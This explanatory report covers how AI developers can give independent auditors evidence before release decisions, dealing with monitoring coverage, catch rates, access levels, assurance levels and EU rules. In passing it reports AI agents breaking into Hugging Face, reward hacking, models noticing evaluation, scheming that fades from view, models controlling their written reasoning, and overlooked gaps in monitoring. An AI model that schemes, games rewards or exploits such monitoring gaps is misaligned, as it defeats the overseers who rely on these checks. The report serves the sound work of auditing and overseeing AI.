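# Showing Independent AI Auditors the Evidence Before Decisions Are Made

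## What does it mean to show auditors the evidence before a decision?

Pre-disclosure means giving an outside assessor the relevant evidence before the assessor reaches a conclusion and before the AI developer makes the decision that the conclusion should inform. Companies that develop advanced AI models hold most of the evidence about whether those models are safe, including transcripts of their own tests, logs of what the models did at work inside the company, incident reports and training data. Outsiders see the finished product and whatever the company decides to publish. Since 2023 some developers have let outside bodies test their models before release, and in 2026 a few began to let outsiders examine records and systems inside the company.

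An assessor is any outside body that tests a developer's models or checks its safety claims. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are only a few dozen in the world, and a handful come up often. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures what AI systems can do on their own and reviews developers' accounts of risk. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue a goal the developer never intended. Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, studies how people might lose control of AI systems. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, builds tools for analysing the behaviour of AI agents and investigates incidents. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart are government bodies that have tested models before release. The AI Evaluator Forum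 is an industry group for assessors, and several assessors have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard on working conditions and conflicts of interest.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks. Its staff already use the model to run agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing code or running experiments. Other AI models, called monitors, read what the agents do and flag anything suspicious. The developer says its monitors catch misbehaving agents, offers this as a reason to think the release is safe, and asks an assessor for an opinion.

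With only outside access, the assessor sends the model prompts through an API, the interface that customers' software uses, and reads its responses. It can set tasks in which cheating would give the model an advantage and count how often the model cheats. The assessor might then honestly report that it found no evidence of sabotage in three weeks of testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give a similar sample conclusion for the lowest level of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*, their proposal for a full auditing regime. They warn that work at that level cannot reveal a gap between a company's documents and its actual practice. The assessor also cannot find out whether the monitors work by sending prompts from outside, because the monitors run on the developer's machines over the developer's own traffic.

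Now the developer adds a ten-page summary, which describes the monitors and reports that they flagged 90 per cent of the misbehaviour in an internal test. This helps because the assessor can ask whether the test attacks were hard and whether the number supports the claim. But the assessor still has to take the number on trust, so any conclusion it publishes should include the words "according to the developer".

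An assessor with access to the underlying logs can give a different kind of answer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) divides the question of whether monitoring works into coverage (does a monitor run on this activity?), accuracy (does it flag bad behaviour when it runs?) and escalation (does the flag reach a reviewer in time to prevent harm?). Suppose the assessor reads a large sample of agent sessions from the logs and finds 100 in which an agent misbehaved. A monitor had run on 80 of those and flagged 72, or 90 per cent. Automatic filters then discarded some flags, and others sat in a queue until the damage was done, so a person saw only 54 in time. The developer's figure of 90 per cent was correct, but the developer was stopping only about half of the misbehaviour.

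The numbers are made up, but real safeguards can also have gaps that a good summary figure doesn't show. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1 per cent of its internal traffic went unmonitored. Yet, as Charnock and colleagues recount, its monitors of written reasoning did not run on the tests during which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Such gaps can also be hard for an outsider to find. When METR examined Anthropic's monitoring from the inside, it found that changing a single setting could make agent traffic much less likely to be monitored at all. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the infrastructure.

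Logs have limits too, because a sample can miss the week when something went wrong. Assessors who work from samples assume that the samples are representative and that nobody at the company is deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues attach exactly those assumptions to their second level of assurance, which already involves months of work.

### Two deadlines

The evidence has to reach the assessor before the assessor concludes and before the developer acts. These are separate requirements, because a developer can meet either deadline and miss the other.

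Suppose the logs in the invented case arrive on day 18 of the 21. The developer can truthfully say it handed over everything before the release. But the assessor has three days for a job that might need a month, and must either base its conclusions on the fraction it has managed to read or have none by the release date. Something similar happens in practice. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its public release and cut the scope of its work to fit. It then got four days. According to the AEF-1 standard, as reported by NPR, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that assessors often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

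The opposite failure, which looks much more respectable, is to show auditors the evidence too late. The developer opens its logs, answers every question and gives the assessor two months, but releases the model on day 21 as planned. The assessment may be excellent, but customers will already have the model when it is finished. This happened with METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report. A risk report is a developer's own written case about the dangers of its models and the adequacy of its safeguards. METR saw unredacted internal materials, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees before it reached its view, but Anthropic had already released the models. Such a review comes too late to inform the release, though it can still improve the next decision or persuade a developer to change something about a model in use.

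A developer that meets both deadlines can still ignore what auditors tell it. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that placing outsiders inside companies may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions. Disclosing evidence before a decision allows the evidence to influence that decision, but whether it does depends on who has the power to delay the decision.

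### Decision points in a model's life

A decision point is a moment when a developer commits to a course of action. Release is the obvious example and a convenient deadline because everyone knows about it in advance, but several other decision points have no public date.

During training, a developer periodically saves versions of the model, called checkpoints, and at each one can stop, repair something or carry on. An assessor who waits for the finished model may lose evidence that existed earlier in training. Charnock and colleagues, drawing on work by Apollo Research, describe how signs of scheming can grow during training and then disappear from view because the model stops writing down the relevant reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. They also cite measurements from one stretch of training of OpenAI's o3. Over that stretch, the rate at which the model's reasoning included remarks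 that it might be under evaluation rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. An assessor who tested only the last checkpoint would not see that increase.

The decision to use the model internally comes next, often well before any release. A developer's own agents may operate with fewer guardrails than the public product and with access to production code, the files that make up the company's models, and the systems that launch new training runs. If only a public launch can trigger a review, a model that the company never intends to sell will never be reviewed. In the invented case, the agents were already working inside the company when the developer called the assessor, though everyone was focused on the release three weeks away.

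Developers keep changing an AI system after release. They may give the model a new tool, loosen a filter or raise the threshold at which a monitor reacts, all without altering the model itself. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and think it can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They propose matching the frequency of assessment to the speed of change, with an in-depth review of governance once or twice a year, a new review when a training run, release or incident warrants one, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily.

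Outsiders cannot see most of the events that are meant to trigger reviews. They depend on the developer to announce, for example, that it is about to widen its agents' permissions, and the parties may disagree about whether such a step counts as a trigger. This is one reason to favour assessors who are present continuously, as Charnock and colleagues do. METR tried a different approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Participating companies supplied their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies rather than particular models, and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of what the companies were releasing.

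### Three neighbouring practices

Pre-disclosure shows evidence to a few people who then report on it, whereas public transparency shows it to everyone. The usual argument for the narrower audience is that some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons and presents deep access for assessors as the alternative to publishing everything. The drawback is that assessors draw public conclusions from private facts, and readers cannot check how they did so. Buck, a member of Redwood Research writing on the forum LessWrong, calls this "evidence-laundering", though he says he means nothing sinister by it. The public then has to trust the assessor instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the assessor is competent and independent.

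Whether testing a model through an external interface counts as pre-disclosure depends on the claim at issue, even when the testing takes place before release. If a developer claims that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, auditors may get a good part of the relevant evidence from API access to a version with the safeguards removed, provided they have enough time to use it. The same access provides almost none of the evidence relevant to claims about monitors, staff procedures or what happened during training.

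An investigation after an incident may use the same logs and interviews, but its purpose is to find out what went wrong. When METR and Redwood Research went into OpenAI in the summer of 2026 to study the Hugging Face break-in, the decisions that had allowed it had already been made. An investigator's findings are evidence for the next decision, and assessors who already have contracts and working accounts from reviews before decisions can start investigating sooner. In July 2026 METR published an outline of the questions that outside investigators should answer after such incidents and the access they might need.

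### Evaluations and audits

People in the field use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely. In the narrower and more useful sense, an evaluation is a test in which an assessor sets a model tasks and measures what it does. An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard, such as a law, an industry code or the developer's own published policy. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any measurement or analysis of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Their audits combine evaluation in this broader sense with verification, the checking of specific claims.

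Buck similarly distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. METR's tests of dangerous capabilities generate facts, while its review of Anthropic's risk report analysed evidence mostly produced by others. He finds it odd that papers on auditing, including the one by Brundage and colleagues, so often conflate the two, since they seem to require different skills and perhaps different organisations. He also suspects that in the period of greatest danger, outsiders will generate only a small part of the facts relevant to risk, and companies will report the rest.

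If he is right about that, pre-disclosure matters most for audits. An evaluator with good access to the model can produce much of its own evidence, but an auditor who wants to know whether flags reached a human reviewer has no substitute for the developer's records. Some work falls in between. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff are to spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception, which amounts to auditing OpenAI's evaluations.

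An audit also needs standards to audit against, and there are few yet for auditors' access. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what information assessors working inside a company should be able to see.

### From GPT-4 to inside access

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that the company has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. METR, then a team within the Alignment Research Center, was among the first testers. It acknowledged at the time that it could conclude little, and wrote that a reliable judgment would require experiments on the final version of the model and the freedom to do its own fine-tuning, meaning further training that might bring out hidden abilities. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described the organisation's early work with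 OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots of pre-release evaluation, and called for formal arrangements with commitments on access.

Two years later, outside testing was broader and usually covered the version being launched. According to OpenAI's answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company gave outside testers both early checkpoints of o3 and the final launch candidates. The testers included METR, Apollo Research, the security firm Pattern Labs and the British and American government institutes. Some of this work clearly came in time to inform the decision, since the two institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

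Testers' access had changed less. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user. The few with more access got it under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Assessments were done once, and companies frequently updated their systems without inviting evaluators back. The exceptions were mostly recent. Government institutes had tried deeper access, including to models' written reasoning and to internal documents, and Brundage and colleagues considered METR's review of the Anthropic risk report one of the first audits at the lowest of their audit levels.

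This began to change in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of its monitoring system. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer, meaning that outsiders get access to systems, staff and documents close to that of employees. The Hugging Face break-in followed in July, and in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give assessors this kind of access. Within days, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had more than 100 signatories. The letter asked all the leading companies to open their training, deployment and oversight practices, and any serious incidents, to independent assessors. METR's team had begun work inside Anthropic by mid-October. OpenAI named its first four assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and safety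 researchers objected almost at once that the access was much narrower than its chief executive had promised.

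## What evidence can a developer hand over, and what does it establish?

A developer can give an assessor access to its working systems, staff and records, which Charnock and colleagues call infrastructure, personnel and documentation. They expect most assessments inside a company to need all three, partly because assessors can check each against the others. Suppose a policy requires a person to look at every serious flag within an hour. The policy document shows only that the rule exists. An engineer might mention in an interview that the review queue backs up at weekends, and the queue's timestamps would show how often this happens.

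### Infrastructure

Assessors with infrastructure access can directly test the developer's systems, including the monitoring pipeline, agents' permissions, sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain an agent) and saved checkpoints.

The two most important numbers for claims about monitoring are coverage and the catch rate. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that a monitor flags among those it sees. Developers usually measure it on test cases they already know to be harmful.

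A coverage figure can disprove a claim that all activity is monitored. It supports a claim of near-complete monitoring only if the assessor also knows what the developer counted as activity. During its pilot at Anthropic, METR found a bug that left calls to subagents (helpers that an agent gives part of its task) unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. If the developer had left subagent calls out of the count, the gap would not have shown up in a coverage percentage. An assessor who can send test traffic through the live pipeline doesn't have to rely on that count.

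Catch rates have a similar weakness, since they measure only how well a monitor detects the kinds of misbehaviour it was tested on. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic tested the monitoring it uses during training on known reward hacks, tricks by which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, and that the monitoring reliably detected around 90 per cent. An assessor with access to the monitor can write harder test cases in case the developer's were too easy, but neither party can test for misbehaviour that nobody has thought of.

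Evidence about sandboxes and permissions tests a different claim, that agents could do little damage even if the monitors missed something. One successful escape refutes the claim that a sandbox holds, but a failure to escape in three weeks supports it only weakly and isn't evidence about agents outside the sandbox. Anthropic reports that only some of its internal agents run in a sandbox, so an assessor would also want to know how the company chooses those agents and what the others can access. Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had yet examined such controls.

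Checkpoints let an assessor test claims about how a model came to behave as it does, and notice warning signs that no longer appear in the finished model. To learn why those signs disappeared, the assessor also needs the training data and tasks used between checkpoints.

### Why "80 per cent detection" can mean 36 per cent

Suppose monitors cover 90 per cent of agent activity, flag 80 per cent of the harmful actions they cover, and staff review half of those flags in time to prevent harm. If harmful actions are equally common in covered and uncovered activity, the share that the developer catches in time is

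0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, or 36 per cent.

Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the monitors cover 900 and flag 720, and staff reach 360 of those in time. Of the 640 that get through, 100 happen where no monitor is running, 180 pass a monitor without being flagged, and 360 are flagged but wait too long in a queue.

The developer's statement of "80 per cent detection" is true only of the middle step. An assessor who saw nothing else would naturally take it as a share of all harmful actions and conclude that one in five gets through, when nearly two in three do. From that figure alone, the overall rate could be anywhere from zero to 80 per cent. The assessor could also wrongly conclude that the monitor is the first thing to fix. A perfect monitor would raise the overall rate from 36 to 45 per cent, while reviewing every flag in time would raise it to 72 per cent without any change to the monitor.

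Even the 36 per cent depends on the assumption that harmful actions are no more common in the uncovered tenth of activity than elsewhere. If 40 per cent of them happen there, the monitors cover only 60 per cent, and the estimate falls to 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 24 per cent. An assessor therefore has to know what kind of activity goes unmonitored as well as how much. The estimate can also be too low, because staff who open the most alarming flags first may reach most of the serious cases in time.

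False alarms help to explain why flags wait for review. Suppose the 1,000 harmful actions are among a million actions in total, and the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless actions it covers. Staff then receive about 9,000 false flags and 720 real ones. The developer could shorten the queue by making the monitor less sensitive, but that would lower the catch rate. So the assessor should ask for the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and the review times from the same period and under the same settings. Otherwise a developer might quote the catch rate of a sensitive monitor and the review times of a less sensitive one.

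Developers may not have all these numbers. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages of its monitoring, and that it occasionally updates filters without checking how many real cases they now miss. Without them, the assessor needs the queue itself, with a record of what the monitor flagged, what later filters discarded and when a person opened each case.

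### Staff

Interviews are most useful for finding out whether people follow written procedures. They also reveal practices that nobody has written down. For instance, an Anthropic employee told METR that strengthening training environments was the company's main defence against reward hacks. An assessor who hears this knows to examine those environments, but still needs other evidence to establish whether the defence works.

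Staff can also demonstrate a procedure or let assessors sit in on meetings. A demonstration shows that the procedure can work when someone is watching. A release meeting may be more informative, because the assessor can observe whether a safety warning makes anyone consider a delay. But employees may censor themselves in front of outsiders or move awkward discussions to a channel the assessor cannot see.

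For some questions, logs can't provide an answer and staff opinion is almost the only evidence. For example, Charnock and colleagues suggest asking alignment researchers whether they expect current techniques to still be reliable in three, six and twelve months. The answers would be forecasts by people with a stake in the matter, but it would be worth knowing if most of them said no.

### Transcripts and other records

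A transcript records what an agent did in a session and sometimes what it wrote while reasoning. An assessor can use flagged transcripts to work out how often the monitor raises false alarms and to refute a claim that staff act on every serious flag, but not to learn what the monitor missed. That requires a large number of unflagged transcripts. In the example above, the monitor missed 280 harmful actions among roughly 990,000 unflagged ones, or about one in 3,500. An assessor who read 1,000 of these at random would have about a three in four chance of finding nothing harmful. It makes more sense to concentrate on the riskiest activity, such as sessions with access to model weights, and to report that the sample was not random. All of this assumes that the transcripts are complete and genuine, which the assessor has to establish separately.

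A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. It can help an assessor tell whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability, refused, or held back on purpose. Charnock and colleagues report that METR also found that giving monitors access to an agent's reasoning raised average catch rates from 52 to 80 per cent. A written plan to deceive the developer is strong grounds for concern, but models can leave things out of their reasoning, so the absence of such a plan is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

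Training can further weaken chains of thought as evidence. Anthropic disclosed that, through a technical error, rewards in 8 per cent of training episodes depended partly on what the model wrote in its reasoning, which could teach a model to write reasoning that earns approval. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's Astra was better than GPT-5.6 at working without written reasoning and at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. An assessor who relies on chains of thought should therefore ask for the training records too.

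Test transcripts help an assessor check the claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. A low score could mean that the model lacked the skill or that its tools broke halfway through, and the transcripts usually show which. But they cannot make up for running the wrong test. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model known as Hacker-Opus, although the model was strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. An assessor who read every transcript of those evaluations could still have been misled.

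Incident logs can support a developer's claim that it responds quickly and repairs what went wrong. They are poor evidence of how often things go wrong, because they contain only what somebody noticed. A log could be short because the company is safe or because it is inattentive. For example, Anthropic initially missed incidents that arose during its own cybersecurity testing, so it could not have logged them at the time.

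Auditors can use records of release decisions to help check whether a developer followed its own policy. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest checking whether any release went ahead despite a documented, unresolved safety concern. They also suggest looking for a case in which the safety framework stopped or altered a decision. This seems a good test, because a framework that has never changed a decision may have little effect. Such records are limited because a company can follow its policy while relying on faulty technical information. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

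The paper concerns internal audit, a company function that reports to the board. It lists evidence by stage of a model's life, but outside assessors could use much the same list.

| Stage | Evidence | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and strategy | Safety framework, unredacted board and risk-committee minutes, stated limits on acceptable risk | Compare actual releases with the stated limits |
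| Data governance | Records of where training data came from, privacy assessments, logs of what filters removed | Trace a worrying output back to its source in the data |
| Model development | Saved model weights, history of changes to training code, bias tests | Confirm that the model tested for safety is the one released |
| Evaluation before release | Unredacted reports of adversarial testing, detailed results of dangerous-capability tests | See whether repairs dealt with the root cause or only with particular prompts |
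| Monitoring after release | Access and security logs, incident reports | Study attacks that safeguards blocked, and verify that incidents led to changes |

Gomez and colleagues' list has no separate stage for internal use, although they warn that outside assurance largely misses it. An assessor would have to add logs of the company's own agents and records of their permissions.

### Three levels of access to a model

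Two published scales try to condense such catalogues into something developers and assessors can refer to in a sentence. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) presents the narrower scale, which combines access to the model, information about it, and time.

At Access Level 1, the assessor has "black-box" access, which means they can send prompts and read outputs. This access includes checkpoints, versions without safety training and raw chains of thought, and the assessor can switch off the input and output filters. The developer discloses the model's standing instructions and tools, the sensitive topics in its training data, performance figures for its safeguards, and assertions about its own test results. These assertions can give little detail. For example, METR received an attestation from OpenAI that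 METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The assessor gets at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues expect this level to provide basic assurance and expose mainly obvious problems, and they consider it suitable for minor updates or low-risk models. This level still gives assessors more than they have often had. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, got a week at most.

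Access Level 2 adds "grey-box" access, a partial view of the model's workings. Assessors can fine-tune the model on their own data, see the probability the model assigned to each piece of its output, and see the results from its safety filters. The probabilities let them estimate how likely a response is with fewer repeated runs. The developer also describes its test methods in detail and discloses how it configures the model and its tools. Assessors still get at least 20 business days. This level should allow more targeted and reliable tests, and is meant for models significantly more capable than their predecessors. The paper describes it as clearly feasible for developers.

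At Access Level 3, or "white-box" access, assessors can inspect and alter the model's internal states, train the model towards their own objective and examine the safety filters directly. They also receive a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports with transcripts, the filters' thresholds and the rules on employee access, and they have more than 20 business days for the assessment. According to the paper, this level should give the most accurate results, based on experiments with openly available models. When the paper came out in January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

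The scale is about testing dangerous capabilities, and it would not have helped much with the monitoring example. An assessor at Level 1 might well receive the 80 per cent figure, because it measures a safeguard's performance. Even the Level 3 list does not include how much internal agent traffic the monitor covers or how long staff take to review flags, so an assessor could have all the model's weights and still be unable to calculate the 36 per cent.

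### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company. A company with poor safeguards could still get a high level, because the auditor could be very confident that they are poor.

Higher levels are supposed to rule out more of what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the whole. For example, a company's flagship product may be tightly controlled while an internal research model has broader permissions and weaker safeguards, or the public interface may be secure while the model weights behind it are easy to steal.

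| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, chains of thought, some internal information, written statements, a few interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policy and documentation, basic safeguard failures | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
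| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, computing records, safety arguments, decision records, interviews across departments | Negligence, cherry-picked results, departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting, major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring or collusion |
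| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new evasion techniques, unknown flaws in cryptography |

In the monitoring example, an AAL-1 auditor would probably have to accept the 80 per cent figure on the company's word. At AAL-2 the auditor reads escalation logs, asks staff how decisions are made in practice and repeats some of the developer's tests, so the auditor could discover the unread half of the flags if it fell within the sample. Brundage and colleagues regard an AAL-3 conclusion as highly likely to be true, though a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes were very high. They intend AAL-4 for such a party, for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United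 States and China.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of that year if companies invested in protecting their secrets and standardising methods, and thought the two highest levels would be possible in 2027 at the earliest. The costs are rough estimates, and the confidence assigned to each level is also a judgment, with no error rate to support it. Experiments are needed to test whether deeper access makes assessors more accurate.

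### Access parity

Whoever writes a fixed list of evidence must know in advance what to put on it. Under access parity, the assessor should instead see whatever the developer's own staff see when they do the same job. In their later paper, on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues propose parity with employees who carry out similar risk assessments or, for alignment questions, with senior alignment researchers. If those employees can search the database of flags, so can the assessor, even if nobody thought of the database when drafting the contract.

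Parity gives assessors equal access only to what the assessment covers, and it helps little when the developer's own risk team is badly informed. If nobody has measured how quickly staff review flags, assessors won't find that figure in the team's files. A developer could even satisfy parity easily by keeping its own team uninformed. This is a reason to give assessors the right to test systems directly and to ask for more information as new questions come up, as Charnock and colleagues also propose.

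Under the proposal, the developer grants requests for further relevant information by default and must give the assessor a specific reason for any refusal. Without a reason, the assessor cannot tell whether a file is sensitive or merely embarrassing. An assessor who knows that the file contains another company's secrets can ask for a redacted copy, or have an employee run the search and report the totals.

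Charnock and colleagues concede that open-ended requests make the security burden harder to predict, and that the developer and the assessor may disagree about whether a request is necessary. Reviewing each request also takes time, and in a three-week assessment a slow answer can have the same effect as a refusal. The public learns about refusals only if the assessor can publish them, so Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports to explain any limits on access.

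## Which laws and codes require it?

No law in the European Union or the United States yet requires an AI developer to give an outside assessor access to its monitoring logs, staff and incident records before releasing a model. The nearest equivalent is a voluntary European code of practice, whose signatories promise outside evaluators a chance to test a model before release. Illinois has passed the first American audit mandate, but its audits are annual and begin in 2028. A rule can look demanding and still let the evidence arrive after the decision, so it helps to check each one for who must disclose what, to whom, by when, and what happens to a company that refuses.

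### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate such models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but the Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the relevant part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

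Signing the EU's Code of Practice is optional. A company can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta declined.

A signatory must give a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must justify the claim that the risks are acceptable and include all relevant evaluation results, along with any available reports from external evaluators. The signatory may redact the report only where national security law requires. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model cheated in 1 per cent of its test runs, five random transcripts would include an example only about 5 per cent of the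 time. The AI Office can ask for more, though by then the model may be on sale.

The report is due by the model's release, so the AI Office might receive it on launch day, and the company doesn't have to wait for a reply. The company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith and receives an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the company's reasons for going ahead and anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape, but it can leave out the evaluation results, the sample transcripts and the external evaluators' reports. The regulator may therefore lack most of the evidence for the company's reasons for up to three weeks after launch.

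The Code is stricter about later changes. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the earlier justification, for instance by giving the model new tools, the company must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with a few exceptions. These rules partly address configuration drift.

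### What external evaluators get under the Code

External evaluators should receive their evidence earlier than the AI Office does. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before release, and Appendix 3.5 requires it to have qualified independent evaluators test the model as part of that assessment. The signatory must give these evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. Access may include the model's internal activations, its chains of thought and a version with few safeguards. Information may include the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, five times the four days SecureBio had with Astra.

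Most of these entitlements are weak. Evaluators get access to model internals "as appropriate", and 20 days is only an example, so a developer could argue that its case needed less access or time. An evaluator who disagrees cannot enforce the Code. However, the developer must either describe in its model report what access it gave or arrange for the evaluators to tell the AI Office directly. This at least makes it harder to present a rushed test as a thorough one.

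A developer can skip external evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that already counts as a safe reference. Roughly, the new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks and create no materially different route to harm, and there must be no known difference that would materially raise the risk. Some exception makes sense, because repeating a four-week evaluation for every minor update would be wasteful. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and it will know of few differences if it hasn't looked hard for them.

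A developer may also go ahead without external evaluators if it searched early and couldn't appoint qualified ones, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. There are only a few dozen assessors in the world, so developers may often be unable to appoint a qualified one. A call of 20 business days followed by an evaluation of the same length takes eight weeks, so a company that starts looking a month before launch has in effect decided to launch without an external evaluation.

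The invented developer who called an assessor three weeks before release left 15 business days for the work, which is too little time by the Code's standard. The assessor might not see the monitoring logs either, because Appendix 3.5 concerns tests of the model, and the information it lists doesn't include records of what agents did inside the company. The assessor could argue that the logs are relevant because evaluations must also examine whether safeguards work, but the Code doesn't settle the point.

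External evaluators also have no guaranteed role at earlier decision points. Signatories must run lighter tests during development, but those tests need not meet the requirements of Appendix 3, including the one on external evaluators. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This access comes too late to inform the release decision, but evaluators may well find problems in time for the next model.

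### What the Commission can demand

The sanctions come from the AI Act, as the Code has no fines of its own. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission could begin enforcement under the Act on 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires providers to keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether they comply. If that isn't enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. An outside assessor could therefore gain access to a general-purpose model even if the developer objects.

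A provider that refuses access, ignores a request or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its recall.

These are strong powers, but neither article requires the Commission to examine a model before release, or at all. The Commission also needs staff who can understand what they receive. After finishing the safety chapter, the experts who chaired the work on it backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and complained that nobody there had the job of monitoring developments in frontier AI.

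### High-risk systems and notified bodies

For some other AI systems, the AI Act does bar providers from selling the system without a certificate from a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to check products before sale. Under Annex VII of the Act, a notified body checking a high-risk AI system examines the provider's quality-management system and technical documentation and, where necessary, gets full access to the training and testing data. It can ask for more evidence or run its own tests. If all other reasonable ways of checking have failed, it can make a reasoned request for the trained model, including its parameters.

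This satisfies both deadlines, since the assessor receives the evidence before reaching a conclusion and reaches that conclusion before the system is sold. However, few systems follow this route. Of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, only certain biometric systems may need a notified body, and even their providers can often avoid it by following official technical standards. Providers of most other listed systems do their own assessments. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products, with Annex VII's rules on data and model access added. A company that trains a general-purpose model doesn't need a notified body merely to release it.

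The EU has also postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

### A model from online platforms

The most explicit rule about giving auditors evidence before they start comes from the regulation of social media and search. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) governs how these audits work. According to its recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain an EU law and guide its interpretation, the platform should promptly send the auditor every document and explanation the auditor needs, and must do so before the audit work begins.

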